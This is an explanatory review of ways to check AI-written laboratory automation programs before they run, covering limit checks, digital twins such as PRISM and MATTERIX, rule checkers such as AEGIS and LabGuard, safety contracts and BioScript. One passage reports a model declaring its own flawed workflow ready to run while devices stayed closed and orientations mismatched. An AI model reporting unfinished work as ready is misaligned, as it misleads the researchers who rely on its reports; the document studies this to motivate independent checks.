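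The best of the 14 models tested scored 0.545 out of 1 across the whole benchmark. The 14 did not include the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so this is not the best that current systems can do. The error analysis covered every kind of task, from molecular design to quantum chemistry, and found that models often submitted chemically invalid results after their tools had run successfully.

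### ChemCrow and the missing solvent

ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, repaired procedures before they ran on RoboRXN, a synthesis robot that IBM Research operates over the internet. Software predicted the procedure for each reaction, and the platform validated it. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* lists "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action" as typical problems, which a person previously had to fix. ChemCrow read the validation results and changed the procedure, for example by adding solvent, until the platform accepted it. The robot then made the insect repellent DEET and three catalysts.

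"Not enough solvent" means the vessel holds too little liquid, the opposite of an overflow. The supplement to the ChemCrow paper describes making DEET in a 100 mL steel reactor, starting with 15 mL of the solvent dichloromethane and 0.3 mL of diethylamine. That fills only about 15% of the reactor, so a minimum volume is a practical concern on this kind of equipment.

Adding solvent brings the program within the platform's limits but also changes the chemistry. If the rate of a reaction is proportional to the concentration of each of two reactants, doubling the volume halves both concentrations and cuts the initial rate to a quarter. A reaction that needed two hours might then be far from complete when the robot stops it. A limits check cannot detect this, and ChemCrow's procedures had no written source to compare them with.

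A wrong amount can also stay well within the limits. The same supplement lists 0.3 mL of diethylamine as 4.1 mmol, but 4.1 mmol weighs 0.3 g and takes up about 0.42 mL, so someone may have confused grams with millilitres. The reactor has room for either volume.

### Inspecting a program step by step

In March 2026, Opentrons announced Protocol Visualization, a tool that displays a simulated run for a person to inspect. Demaitre (2026) reports in *Opentrons introduces dynamic simulation, visualization for AI-generated lab workflows* that the tool works with programs for the Flex, a newer Opentrons robot, including those written by the company's own language-model system. The company scheduled it for version 9.0 of its app in April.

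Users can move through the simulated run one action at a time or jump along a timeline. According to Automation World's *Opentrons Flex Gets Protocol Visualization Tool to Simulate Robotic Lab Workflows* (2026), they can see the pipette's movements, liquid handling, the position of plates and racks, and the status of attached modules. A closer view of a single slot shows the volume in each well, with changes visible at the microlitre scale. The simulation doesn't use the robot, so the robot can continue with other work.

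This kind of inspection can find faults that don't break any of the platform's limits. In the AutoLabs example, a model that mistook a 1% solution for the pure substance would dispense 2 µL instead of 200 µL. An automatic simulator accepts both amounts, but a chemist who expects a nearly half-full well may notice that it is almost empty. But the chemist has to be looking at the right well at the right moment. Opentrons chief executive James Atwood told Demaitre that the tool can handle 10,000 or more actions. At one second each, watching 10,000 actions would take nearly three hours.

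Neither article says how many faults users find with the tool. Atwood's claim that the tool lets researchers understand "exactly how the robot will behave" is too strong. He says in the same interview that many problems become visible only when researchers physically run an experiment.

### When the model of the platform is wrong

According to UniteLabs' *Simulation*, the documentation for a set of simulated liquid-handling robots, the robots report overfilled wells, attempts to draw more liquid than a well contains, missing pipette tips and two items in the same position. They do not report collisions or positions the arm cannot reach, because detecting these requires a model of the robot's movements. The simulation also leaves out flow rates, pressure and clots. Rohrbach and colleagues encountered physical failures of this kind on the Chemputer, including blockages and emulsions, in which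 two liquids that should form layers stay mixed.

UniteLabs argues for a simple simulation that covers only the volumes, tips and positions that the software tracks. It says a model of the physics produces false confidence where it is wrong and false alarms where it is too cautious. This is a good reason to leave out untested physics, but a simple model can also produce false confidence if its numbers are wrong.

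The most ordinary reason for a wrong simulation result is that the hardware graph no longer matches the equipment on the bench. Rohrbach and colleagues made the Chemputer's modules easy to remove for maintenance or rearrangement, and each change leaves the graph out of date until someone edits it. If a chemist replaces the 250 mL reactor with a 100 mL one during cleaning and doesn't edit the graph, the simulator still calculates that 131 mL fills 52% of the vessel, and the real vessel overflows. The opposite swap could make the simulator report an overflow that wouldn't happen. Missing devices can also go unnoticed, because UniteLabs lets a simulated program activate any module listed in the configuration, whether or not it is attached to the robot.

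Dead volume is liquid that stays in tubes, valves and the bottoms of bottles. One metre of tubing with an inner diameter of 1.6 mm holds about 2 mL. If the tube from the sulfuric acid bottle is full of air when the pump draws 1 mL, the acid gets only halfway along it and the pump delivers 1 mL of air to the reactor. The simulator then records 51 mL of liquid, including the acid catalyst, when the reactor holds 50 mL and no catalyst. To prevent this, the robot has to fill the tube before measuring out the acid, and the simulator has to count the extra acid this uses. In the simulation, a bottle containing exactly 90 mL of ethyl acetate also has enough for three extractions, but if the tube cannot reach the last 5 mL, the third portion will be short.

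Device ranges can be wrong because people usually type them into a file. *Huber Chiller*, a page in the documentation for the open-source lab control software flowchem, includes a sample configuration that sets a chiller's range from −100 °C to 250 °C. According to its comments, users can narrow this range to suit the rest of the reaction system. If someone copies the sample for a device whose maximum is 60 °C, a simulator that reads the file will accept the 65 °C reflux step.

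Even with a correct temperature range, the check can miss a problem, because a chiller's limits describe the fluid it circulates, not the reaction mixture. A chiller with a true maximum of 65 °C could pass the check and still leave the methanol a few degrees below its boiling point for the full two hours.

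## Simulating robot movements in a digital twin

On a Chemputer, liquids travel through fixed tubes and the flasks stay in place, so a model of volumes, temperatures and device limits covers most of the mechanics. Other laboratories use a robot arm to carry samples between separate machines. To run the methyl benzoate reaction in a plate of small wells, for example, an arm might move the plate from a liquid handler to a heater and then to an instrument that measures the product. When the plate arrives at the heater, the lid must be open and the position inside must be free. The arm must also avoid hitting anything on the way.

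A digital twin lets software simulate these movements in a virtual copy of the laboratory. *PRISM*, a system from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, uses one to check workflows that language models write. A workflow here is the list of commands that coordinates all the machines, some of which also run their own programs, such as an OT-2 script.

### Planning the experiment

PRISM first produces a plan in plain English. One agent searches the web for a published method, a second turns it into numbered pipetting steps, a third looks for mistakes, and a fourth corrects them. The Argonne group compared these four agents with a single prompt for the whole job. The test experiment was a PCR assay, which copies a piece of DNA through repeated heating and cooling. A fluorescent dye shows whether copies have formed.

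When the prompt specified every volume and well, GPT-5 wrote a correct plan on the first attempt in both arrangements. Given only the goal and some basic constraints, it made small mistakes but corrected them within three rounds. Two Claude and two Gemini models did not fully succeed in three rounds, and some of their plans got worse as the models corrected them.

The scoring favoured GPT-5 somewhat because the group's reference was one of GPT-5's own plans, which a biologist had validated. That plan was bound to get a perfect score, while an equally good but different plan from another model could lose points.

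### Building the twin

The Argonne laboratory has an OT-2 and a robot arm on a rail, along with a plate sealer, a peeler that removes the seal, a thermocycler (the machine that heats and cools the PCR mixture) and a plate reader, which measures light from the wells. The group obtained 3D computer models of the machines from manufacturers and public collections, but these were only static shapes. They added collision surfaces, which let the software calculate when two objects touch, and joints, which let arms and lids move. They measured the real robots to find where each joint belonged. Then they measured the room and placed the virtual machines in matching positions in Omniverse, NVIDIA's 3D simulation software.

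MADSci, the laboratory's control software, works the same way with the twin as with the real machines. It checks that every machine and command in the workflow exists, then sends the commands in order. For a simulation, the group replaces only the modules that connect MADSci to the machines. The virtual machines then carry out the commands and report success or failure. ACRA similarly uses XDL's own parser, because a separately written test program could interpret a command differently from the software that later runs it.

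The twin can detect these faults:

| Fault | How the simulation detects it |
|---|---|
| Collision | The surfaces of two objects touch unexpectedly |
| Absent plate | A virtual ray finds no plate where the arm should pick one up |
| Empty gripper | The arm has no plate when a command tells it to put one down |
| Unreachable position | The target is out of reach or beyond a joint's limit |

The software ignores intended contact, such as a gripper closing on a plate. Any other contact stops the run and produces a message that names the two objects. The language model receives this message and rewrites the workflow.

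The virtual machines did not need to be positioned exactly, because the real arm moves only between preset locations. For the same reason, the twin is more useful for catching arm movements made at the wrong time than for confirming that a new path is clear.

### The PCR workflow

*Supplementary Information for PRISM* (2026) reproduces the machine documentation that the models received. Under its rules, one correct workflow is:

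```
 1  OT-2: combine the reagents in the plate
 2  arm: OT-2 → exchange station
 3  arm: exchange station → sealer
 4  sealer: seal
 5  thermocycler: open
 6  arm: sealer → exchange station
 7  arm: exchange station → thermocycler
 8  thermocycler: close
 9  thermocycler: run program 5
10  thermocycler: open
11  arm: thermocycler → exchange station
12  arm: exchange station → peeler
13  peeler: peel
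14  plate reader: open
15  arm: peeler → plate reader
16  plate reader: close
17  plate reader: measure
18  plate reader: open
```

The exchange station is for changing the plate's orientation. The OT-2 and the thermocycler hold plates in a different orientation from the other machines, and the arm cannot turn a plate during a direct transfer.

The group had six models write the workflow. Five of them left out the commands that open the thermocycler and the plate reader before the arm inserts the plate (5 and 14 in the list). On the real machines, the arm would have pushed the plate into a closed device. Only GPT-5 wrote a correct workflow on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 came second with an F1 of 0.94, the score for a workflow that lacks two of 18 commands and is otherwise perfect. As with the AutoLabs scores, a workflow can score close to 1 and still contain a fault that ruins the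 experiment.

The other models needed two or three simulation runs:

| Runs until the workflow passed | Models |
|---|---|
| One | GPT-5 |
| Two | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Three | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (with a necessary step still missing) |

After a message about one closed device, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every instance of the mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the instance in the message, so the next run stopped at the other device.

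All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released better ones, so the results show what kind of mistake to look for but not how often current models make it. The group also tested the models on Cell Painting, a procedure that stains cells for microscopy. It is longer, with more pipetting steps, but uses fewer kinds of machine, and all six models wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt. Coordinating the machines therefore seems to have caused more trouble than the length of the procedure.

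### Catching a closed lid without a twin

The documentation already told the models to open both devices before inserting a plate. It also said that a direct transfer cannot change the plate's orientation. A program could enforce these rules without any 3D models:

```
before the arm moves a plate into a device:
    if the device is closed:                     report an error
    if another plate is already there:           report an error
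    if the transfer changes the orientation:     report an error
```

A limits model that records the status of each device could include these rules. The Argonne group did not compare the twin with such a model, so it is unclear how many of the faults required a twin to detect. In this workflow, none of the common faults may have required one.

Rules like these would also have found a mistake in the documentation. Its complete example moves a plate directly from the OT-2 to the sealer, even though the two hold plates in different orientations. A model that copied the example would produce a faulty transfer, so every example is worth running through the checks before it goes into a prompt.

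### Self-review without the simulation

The group also tested whether a model could find its own mistakes with the simulation turned off. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a deliberately flawed plan that would put two plates in the plate reader at once. The model's first workflow had this conflict, omitted the commands to open the devices, and included transfers with mismatched orientations.

When the group asked the model to review its work, the model moved the first plate to the exchange station because two plates could not share the reader. But the second plate had to be reoriented at that station. In another review, the model corrected this by sending the first plate back to the OT-2. It then labeled the workflow ready to run, although the devices were still closed and the orientations still didn't match.

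The model found conflicts between its own steps but missed those with the machines' rules. This is good evidence that a model's approval of its own workflow is not enough, but it comes from one model and one scenario. The group did not report how many simulation runs the same model would have needed to repair this workflow. If the prompt included the documentation's faulty example, it may have contributed to the orientation errors.

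### A passing workflow with a missing step

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's workflow passed every check in the simulation but did not peel the seal off the plate before the reader measured it. The arm can move a sealed plate as easily as an unsealed one, so nothing collided. A researcher noticed the omission and wrote an error message by hand, and the model then added the step.

This false pass was avoidable, because the plan listed peeling as a separate step. Checking the workflow against the plan would have revealed that the peeling step was missing, and so would a rule that the plate reader accepts only unsealed plates.

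The twin also cannot check what a machine does while its lid is closed. The workflow identifies the heating cycle only as program 5, so the simulation accepts whatever temperatures are stored under that number. The last step is listed in the documentation as an absorbance reading, which measures how much light the sample blocks, but the physical experiment measured fluorescence. The simulation does not reveal this mismatch because both measurements involve the same movement of a plate into a reader.

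After a workflow passes in the twin, a researcher in the Argonne group reviews its science. The group then ran a PCR protocol from PRISM on the real machines without anyone intervening between steps. The wells that contained the DNA to be copied fluoresced strongly, the control wells stayed at the baseline, and the readings were consistent with those from the same assay done by hand. The run shows that the whole process can work, but one successful assay is little evidence of how often a workflow that passes in the twin fails on the hardware. The group could not test Cell Painting physically because the laboratory has no automated plate washer or suitable microscope.

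### Adding liquids and reactions

PRISM does not simulate liquids, reactions or biology. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin that simulates some of these. It represents liquids and powders as large numbers of particles that move and collide, so it can simulate a robot pouring from a beaker. Its semantics engine calculates things that robot simulators normally leave out, such as the temperature of a beaker on a hot plate and the progress of a reaction.

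A reaction in MATTERIX proceeds only while its ingredients are present and the temperature is within a range that the user sets. The user can enter a fixed rate constant or have it change with temperature according to the Arrhenius equation:

k = A e^(−Eₐ/RT)

Here k is the rate constant, Eₐ is the energy barrier of the reaction, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature, and A is a constant for that reaction. A twin with this equation could show how much a reaction would slow if a repair lowered its temperature. If the methyl benzoate reaction had an energy barrier of 80 kJ/mol, lowering the temperature from 65 °C to 60 °C to suit a weak heater would slow it by about a third.

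The simulation's accuracy depends on the chemistry that the user supplies, and a simulation based on the wrong reaction type would still produce a smooth, believable curve. In one demonstration, a robot places a beaker of ethanol and hydroiodic acid on a heater, and the simulation follows the formation of ethyl iodide for 2,000 seconds. Darvish and colleagues classify this reaction as S_N1, in which the rate depends on the concentration of just one reactant. Textbooks assign simple alcohols such as ethanol to S_N2, in which the rate depends on both reactants.

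MATTERIX also cannot yet simulate gases in reactions. In the methyl benzoate synthesis, it could model the robot adding sodium bicarbonate solution to the acidic mixture, but not the carbon dioxide that makes the step hazardous in a closed vessel.

*ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) concentrates on the processes and leaves out the robot's movements. Its software has modules for reactions, heating, separation, distillation and crystallisation, among others. Before each action, the software checks whether the necessary conditions exist. If they do, it calculates the new state and checks that too before accepting it. If a check fails, it returns to the last accepted state and records the failed attempt.

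One scripted test of ChemWorld deliberately starts by trying to separate two layers before any have formed. ChemWorld rejected the action, and the experiment continued from the unchanged state through 18 more actions. The same kind of check could catch the faulty methyl benzoate program that extracts before adding the bicarbonate solution, when there is no separate layer to draw off.

ChemWorld passed all of the tests that Qiu and colleagues ran, including tests with 192 deliberately invalid actions. The tests checked whether the software follows its own rules. Qiu and colleagues have not calibrated it against real instruments and do not claim that it reproduces real chemistry. They built it to study how AI agents experiment, and its material properties are invented, so a laboratory would have to replace them with measured ones before using it to check a program.

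### Comparing simulations with real experiments

Darvish and colleagues tested MATTERIX with a real robot arm that copied the movements of the simulated one. The robot succeeded in nine of 12 attempts to pick up a beaker and place it on a hot plate. It picked up the beaker incorrectly twice and misplaced it once. The causes included errors in locating the beaker with a camera and differences in size between real objects and their virtual copies.

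The robot also poured water successfully in nine of ten attempts. It poured 59.6 mL on average, close to the 61.3 mL in the simulation, but the real amounts varied almost twice as much (a spread of 7.9 mL, against 4.4 mL). In one case, the simulated pour failed because the virtual table was the wrong size and the beaker fell off it. The real pour succeeded, so a checker that relied on this twin would have raised a false alarm.

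One test of simulated reactions compared a simulated colour change with a real one. Hydrogen peroxide turned iodide into iodine, which forms a dark complex with starch. The reaction was faster in the simulation than in the laboratory. This error is more dangerous than the reverse, because a program with a fixed waiting time could pass in the simulation and then move on before the real reaction had finished.

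Google's VERID is a lighter twin that tracks volumes, lids, pipette tips and container dimensions. Delley, Coller and colleagues tested it with coloured dyes in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026). In one experiment, an AI agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected this because the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The agent changed its program to mix the dye with seven tips, which span 63.0 mm.

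The repair avoided the collision but led to a measurement error. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, and each later added about 4.9 µL (41%) more than intended. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, so at first it looked like the faulty one. The simulation did not model liquid clinging to a tip, and the agent found the cause only by running further experiments on the robot.

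VERID also passed a program that was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each of 11 steps. On the robot, most of the dyes became only 1.4 to 1.5 times more dilute per step, because the tips worked at the very bottom of the wells and the dye settled there. If every step diluted by a factor of 1.45, the last well would be about 60 times more dilute than the first, instead of 2,048 times. Side-view video helped a person identify the cause. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, the average dilution factor per step was between 1.92 and 1.99.

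The closest agreement between simulation and measurement comes from a narrow model fitted to sensor readings. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent model the flow of liquid through the tubes of an existing platform. In 12 tests not used for fitting, the liquid took 5 to 10 minutes to pass through, and the predictions were off by less than 1.4 seconds. The tests used a pure solvent with the reactor's lamp off, so they support predictions about timing but not chemistry.

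### The cost of a twin

Darvish and colleagues say that two of the main obstacles to using digital twins in chemistry are the effort of creating the virtual environment and the specialist skills this requires. Developing a robotic system without a twin is also slow. Their earlier system for solid-state chemistry, which they built entirely in the laboratory, took three years.

AI agents are reducing the time needed to build a digital twin. Bai and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to find or build 3D models of the equipment from photographs, product documents and existing design files. For the flow platform, the agent produced a twin and a first model of 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. This was helped by the fact that the platform was already assembled and its designers had published supporting files. An operator still had to help because the camera images did not show how deep a needle should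 go into a vial.

A quickly built twin still needs testing, because its collision check covers only the objects in the model. Bai and colleagues' software represents the robot as a set of spheres and the surroundings as boxes and surfaces. It reports a collision when a sphere's centre comes closer to an obstacle than the sphere's radius. If a chemist leaves a bottle on the bench and nobody adds it to the twin, the software treats a path through the bottle as clear.

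The checking software can also be at fault. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025), which covers widely used robot software, describes a case where the program failed to pass an obstacle's shape to the collision check, so the robot could hit it. In another case, the software checked too far ahead and raised false warnings when the robot passed close to obstacles. A laboratory can test for both faults by giving the twin one movement that should collide and another that should narrowly miss.

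The twin needs maintenance for as long as the laboratory uses it, because moving a machine or fitting a different gripper can make it inaccurate. Bai and colleagues' system updates the twin from the machines' status reports and compares camera images with views of the virtual scene. But some machines failed without reporting an error, and a twin that relied on those reports would have shown them as working. The twin was aligned closely enough with the real laboratory for the arm to carry plates along paths planned in it, but gripping and inserting the plates to within a millimetre required cameras and force sensors on the real robot.

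A twin is most useful where robot arms follow new paths or the layout changes often, and where a collision could damage expensive equipment. A laboratory that repeats a few assays between preset positions can catch many steps in the wrong order with simple rules about lids, seals and occupied places. For making methyl benzoate on a Chemputer, a twin of the moving parts would add little, and the time would be better spent keeping the hardware graph accurate.

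## Checking laboratory rules

Rules about lids, seals and occupied places protect the machines. Laboratories also have rules that protect the result. A program can break these even if it is valid, matches the source procedure and runs without errors on the platform.

A common example is using the same pipette tip for a sample and its control. In a PCR assay, one well receives water instead of DNA. This well, the no-template control, should stay dark. If it fluoresces, stray DNA has got in somewhere. Suppose an OT-2 program fills three wells like this:

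```python
sources = [tubes["A1"], tubes["A2"], tubes["A3"]]   # DNA, DNA, water
targets = [plate["A1"], plate["A2"], plate["A3"]]
pipette.transfer(5, sources, targets)
```

By default, the `transfer` command uses one tip for the whole list, so the same tip goes from the second DNA sample into the water. PCR roughly doubles the DNA in every cycle, so a single stray copy could become about 34 billion after 35 cycles, and the biologist could no longer trust the signal in the other wells. Adding `new_tip="always"` to the command prevents this.

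The earlier checks would all accept the faulty version. The command is correct Python, it moves the right volumes to the right wells, and a tip is attached throughout. Written procedures rarely mention changing the tip, because trained biologists do it without being told.

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples from other assays. In a Bradford assay, which measures protein by a colour change, the robot should dispense the standards (samples of known concentration) from weakest to strongest, because residue from a strong standard distorts a weak one more than the reverse. In a drug-screening assay, the control wells must never receive the drug.

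### From a sentence to a rule

To test a rule, software needs to know when it applies, what must be true and how serious a violation is. The tip rule could look like this:

```
sentence:   Use a fresh tip between DNA samples and the no-template control.
scope:      PCR programs; every transfer into a no-template control
condition:  the tip has not touched DNA since the robot picked it up
severity:   error (block the program)
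```

Limiting a rule's scope prevents false alarms. A robot can safely use one tip to fill 96 empty wells with the same buffer, but a rule that required a fresh tip for every transfer would reject a program that does this.

A rule's condition has to refer to something the checker can determine. A basic simulator records whether a tip is attached. To check a rule about tips that have touched DNA, it would also have to record what each tip has touched, and someone would have to label the tubes that contain DNA.

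The severity determines the response. An error blocks the program, while a warning goes to a person who decides whether it matters.

AEGIS, Argonne National Laboratory's checker for OT-2 programs, stores 22 rules in a similar format in a JSON file. Each rule has an identifier, a sentence in English, a severity and a list of the assays it covers. A user can add an assay by editing the file, without changing the checking software.

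### Testing programs with AEGIS

AEGIS leaves the rules in English and uses a language model to apply them. A single prompt contains the rules, a reference on Opentrons commands and the program. The model has to identify the assay, check each rule, list the wells where the program breaks one, and pass or fail the program. A separate part of AEGIS monitors the pipette with a camera during the run.

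Setty and colleagues tested the checker on 24 programs covering five kinds of assay. They took 11 programs from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library and planted one fault in each of the other 13, such as a missing ingredient or a dilution series in the wrong direction.

The models also flagged two of the 11 programs labelled correct. Both were official Opentrons tutorials on serial dilution, and both did reuse a tip where they should not have. As with the faulty example in PRISM's documentation, a user or language model that copied these tutorials would copy the fault. The group relabelled them as faulty, which brought the totals to 15 faulty programs and nine correct ones. Relabelling flagged programs corrects some apparent false alarms, but it cannot reveal a fault that every model missed.

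The F1 score, which earlier measured how well two lists of steps matched, here measures how well a checker finds faults:

F1 = 2 × faults found / (2 × faults found + false alarms + faults missed)

A checker that finds all 15 faults and raises one false alarm scores 30/31, or 0.968. The number of false alarms is in brackets:

| Language model | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.968 (1) | 0.909 (3) |
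| o4-mini | 0.968 (1) | 0.800 (6) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.968 (1) | 0.789 (8) |
| GPT-4o | 0.938 (2) | 0.789 (8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.909 (3) | 0.789 (8) |

With the rules, every model found all 15 faults, so the scores differ only because of false alarms. Without the rules, only o4-mini seems to have missed a fault. It would have scored 0.833 if it had found all 15 with six false alarms, but it scored 0.800, which implies that it missed one. The missed fault was presumably in a tutorial, because Setty and colleagues report that o4-mini found all 13 planted faults.

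The rules reduce false alarms by limiting what counts as a fault. Without them, a model can object to anything that looks unusual. GPT-4o rejected eight of the nine correct programs when it checked them without the rules, and a laboratory would soon ignore a checker that did this. With the rules, Claude Opus 4 raised one false alarm, on a program that picks up and drops every tip with separate commands. This style is uncommon, but each tip was fresh.

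The group also tried the rules without a language model, using software that searches the code for suspicious patterns. It found ten of the 15 faults and scored 0.741, which implies two false alarms. Four of the missed faults required following the program's logic. Pattern searches have difficulty with cases like the `transfer` example, where the tip reuse comes from a default setting and the command contains no text for a pattern to match.

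The checker's remaining errors are all false alarms. Setty and colleagues are too generous in calling these harmless, because in a repair loop a false alarm prompts the model to change a correct program. The checker found all 13 planted faults, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because 13 is a small number and each fault broke a rule on the list. The group acknowledges that its test measures how well the checker applies written rules, not whether it can find other mistakes.

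Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, tied for the best score. It took about 57 seconds per program on a free online service, compared with about 6 seconds for GPT-4o. The difference hardly matters before a run of several hours. But the model has 550 billion parameters, which makes it too large to run on an ordinary laboratory computer.

### Translating a safety manual

A person can write 22 rules by hand, but a laboratory may have hundreds in its manuals and chemical data sheets. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a language model to translate such rules into a form that ordinary code can test. One of their examples is a rule about hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient in bleach, and the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas. The translation has six fields:

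| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Scope | Pouring, transferring, mixing |
| Condition | Nothing incompatible is already in the destination |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

A compiler selects a ready-made test for this type of rule and fills in the substances and limits. After that, LabGuard no longer needs the language model. Before each action, the completed test checks the rule against the laboratory's current state, which includes the contents, volume and temperature of every container. LabGuard runs these tests while a simulated robot is working, but they could also use the states that a simulator calculates before a run.

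To train the model, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements in PubChem, chemical references and experts. They reworded these to make 812 examples covering 15 types of rule. They then left each of the four sources out of training in turn and tested the model on the rules from that source.

The model was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule covers, with an average F1 of 0.79. It was much worse at the rule's condition, which it reproduced exactly only 23% of the time. Even when the model identifies the right actions, a wrong condition makes the software apply the wrong test to them.

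Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of simulated runs when the language model translated the rules before its special training, and still occurred in 23.8% after it. Both figures come from runs with rules, so the drop shows the benefit of better translation, not the benefit of having rules at all.

Another test used 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Rules translated by LabGuard caught 41 of the 70, and rules translated by simple text patterns caught 34. Correct translations, written by people, caught 54. The other 16 scenarios needed types of rule that LabGuard does not have, such as one that tracks the heat a reaction releases. Of LabGuard's 29 misses, 13 were therefore due to translation and 16 to missing rule types. The correct translations also caused false alarms in four of the 30 safe scenarios.

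### Testing every state of a plan

A more formal method works out every state a plan would produce and tests the rules in each one. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) collect the rules for a task in a "safety contract". It contains invariants, which must always be true; guards, which must be true before a particular action; and abort conditions, which must never be true.

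The software executes the plan symbolically, calculating each state in turn as a hardware simulator does. If s₀ is the starting state and each action aᵢ changes state sᵢ₋₁ into sᵢ, the plan passes when:

```
every invariant is true in every state s₀, s₁, …, sₙ
every guard for action aᵢ is true in state sᵢ₋₁
every abort condition is false in every state s₀, s₁, …, sₙ
```

The methyl benzoate procedure gives no temperature for "cool". Suppose a program cools the mixture from 65 °C to 45 °C before adding the bicarbonate solution. This is valid XDL, it agrees with the text, and the platform can do it. But suppose the laboratory also has a rule that acidic mixtures must cool to 40 °C or below before anyone adds bicarbonate, because gas released in a hot solvent can make it boil over. With a 250 mL reactor, the contract might be:

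```
invariant:  the reactor holds at most 225 mL
guard:      before adding bicarbonate, the reactor is at 40 °C or below
abort:      the reactor is above 80 °C
```

The software calculates these states:

| State | Step just completed | Volume | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₃ | Add 1 mL sulfuric acid | 51 mL | 25 °C |
| s₄ | Heat to 65 °C for 2 hours | 51 mL | 65 °C |
| s₅ | Cool to 45 °C | 51 mL | 45 °C |
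| s₆ | Add 50 mL bicarbonate solution | 101 mL | about 35 °C |

The invariant is true in all four states and the abort condition is false. The guard applies to the last step, so the software tests it in s₅, the state just before. The reactor is then at 45 °C, which is above the limit, so the program fails. Testing the guard in s₆ would have missed the violation, because by then the cool bicarbonate solution has brought the calculated temperature below the limit. The model can repair the program by changing 45 to 25.

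Before a run, an abort condition works the same way as a negated invariant. The two differ only during execution, when Obi and colleagues' system tests abort conditions before and after each action but invariants only afterwards.

A guard might also depend on something the simulation does not represent, such as whether the reactor is open to the air. The checker then has to report that it could not test the guard, because treating an unknown value as acceptable would produce a false pass.

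The evidence for contracts is still limited. Obi and colleagues worked with robots for everyday tasks such as fetching a drink, and their main figures measure an earlier stage that decides whether to accept a command. On 230 commands, their system accepted 93% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o alone also accepted none of the unsafe ones, but it accepted only 52% of the safe ones, much like the models that AEGIS used without rules. The group also tested its contracts on a real robot, but did not report how many faulty plans the contracts caught.

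### Chemical groups as types

Chemists had a formal check for unsafe mixtures well before language models wrote chemistry programs. Ott, Loveless and colleagues (2018) designed BioScript, a programming language for chips that move tiny droplets of liquid. Many programming languages give every value a type, such as number or text, and reject operations that make no sense for those types. BioScript does the same with chemicals. Its types are the 68 reactivity groups that two US government agencies have used to classify 9,800 chemicals.

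A table records which groups of chemicals are safe to mix. If any chemical in one group is incompatible with any chemical in another, the compiler rejects every mixture of the two groups. When a mixture is allowed, the result belongs to the groups of its products and of both ingredients, because some of each ingredient may remain unreacted. The compiler also treats the ingredient droplets as used up, so a later step cannot use them again. Ott and colleagues proved that a program that passes never combines two groups that the table marks as unsafe.

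In a shorter version of the paper, Ott, Loveless and colleagues describe testing the language on five real accidents. One was an explosion after a student added acetone to a mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide. BioScript rejected all five programs and accepted every known safe assay in the test.

The proof is only as reliable as the table, which treats whole groups of chemicals alike. Chemists mix water with acetonitrile every day as a solvent for liquid chromatography, but the paper lists a program that does this as dangerous, on the grounds that it produces hydrogen cyanide. BioScript also ignores temperature, volume and concentration, so it would treat adding bicarbonate in small portions the same as adding it all at once. Programmers can override a rejection, but if they have to do so for ordinary solvents, they may also override one that is correct.

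### Fixed code or a language model

*BioMARS* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that grows cells with two robot arms. GPT-4o turns each instruction into calls to a set of 11 functions, such as `add_liquid` and `centrifuge`. A rule-based checker then looks for missing steps, wrong parameters, values out of range and overfilled containers. On 300 protocol steps, accuracy was 96.4% with the checker and 92.4% without it, or about 11 wrong steps instead of 23. In one case, the instruction was to resuspend cells in 10 mL of fresh medium. The version without the checker left out the step of first adding the medium, and the full system inserted it.

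Even with 96.4% accuracy per step, a 15-step protocol would be entirely correct only about 58% of the time if errors were independent. The checker corrects some faults itself instead of sending them back, so it should record any correction that changes the experiment, such as reducing a volume.

Fixed code gives the same answer every time, and a laboratory can test it with programs that should pass and programs that should fail. It works better when a rule depends on recorded values, such as temperatures, volumes or the history of a tip. A language model is more useful when a rule depends on what the program is for. In AEGIS, the models worked out the assay from the code's structure, variable names and comments, which a simple pattern search cannot do reliably. However, a wrong comment could mislead the model.

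Checking the tip rule takes both judgement and code. A language model could identify which well is the control, the one judgement that code cannot make, and a biologist could confirm it. Code could then track what each tip touches.

The two approaches also fail differently. If LabGuard mistranslates a rule, every later check of that rule is wrong, but an expert can find the error by reading the translation once. In AEGIS, a model can misapply a correct rule. That error may affect only one program, but someone would have to review that program to notice it.

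### When the right rule is missing

Fixed code cannot catch a fault it has no rule for, as LabGuard's 16 missed scenarios show. A rule can also be missing because the compiler could not process it. LabGuard rejects translations it cannot turn into a test. This is safer than running a meaningless test, but the laboratory lacks the rule's protection until someone fixes the translation.

Setty and colleagues argue that AEGIS would handle a missing rule better, because models without rules raised too many alarms rather than too few. But their test removed all 22 rules at once. A model that has 21 rules and instructions to check them one by one might check only those 21 and pass a program that breaks the missing rule. A laboratory could test this by deleting one rule at a time and rechecking a program that breaks the deleted rule.

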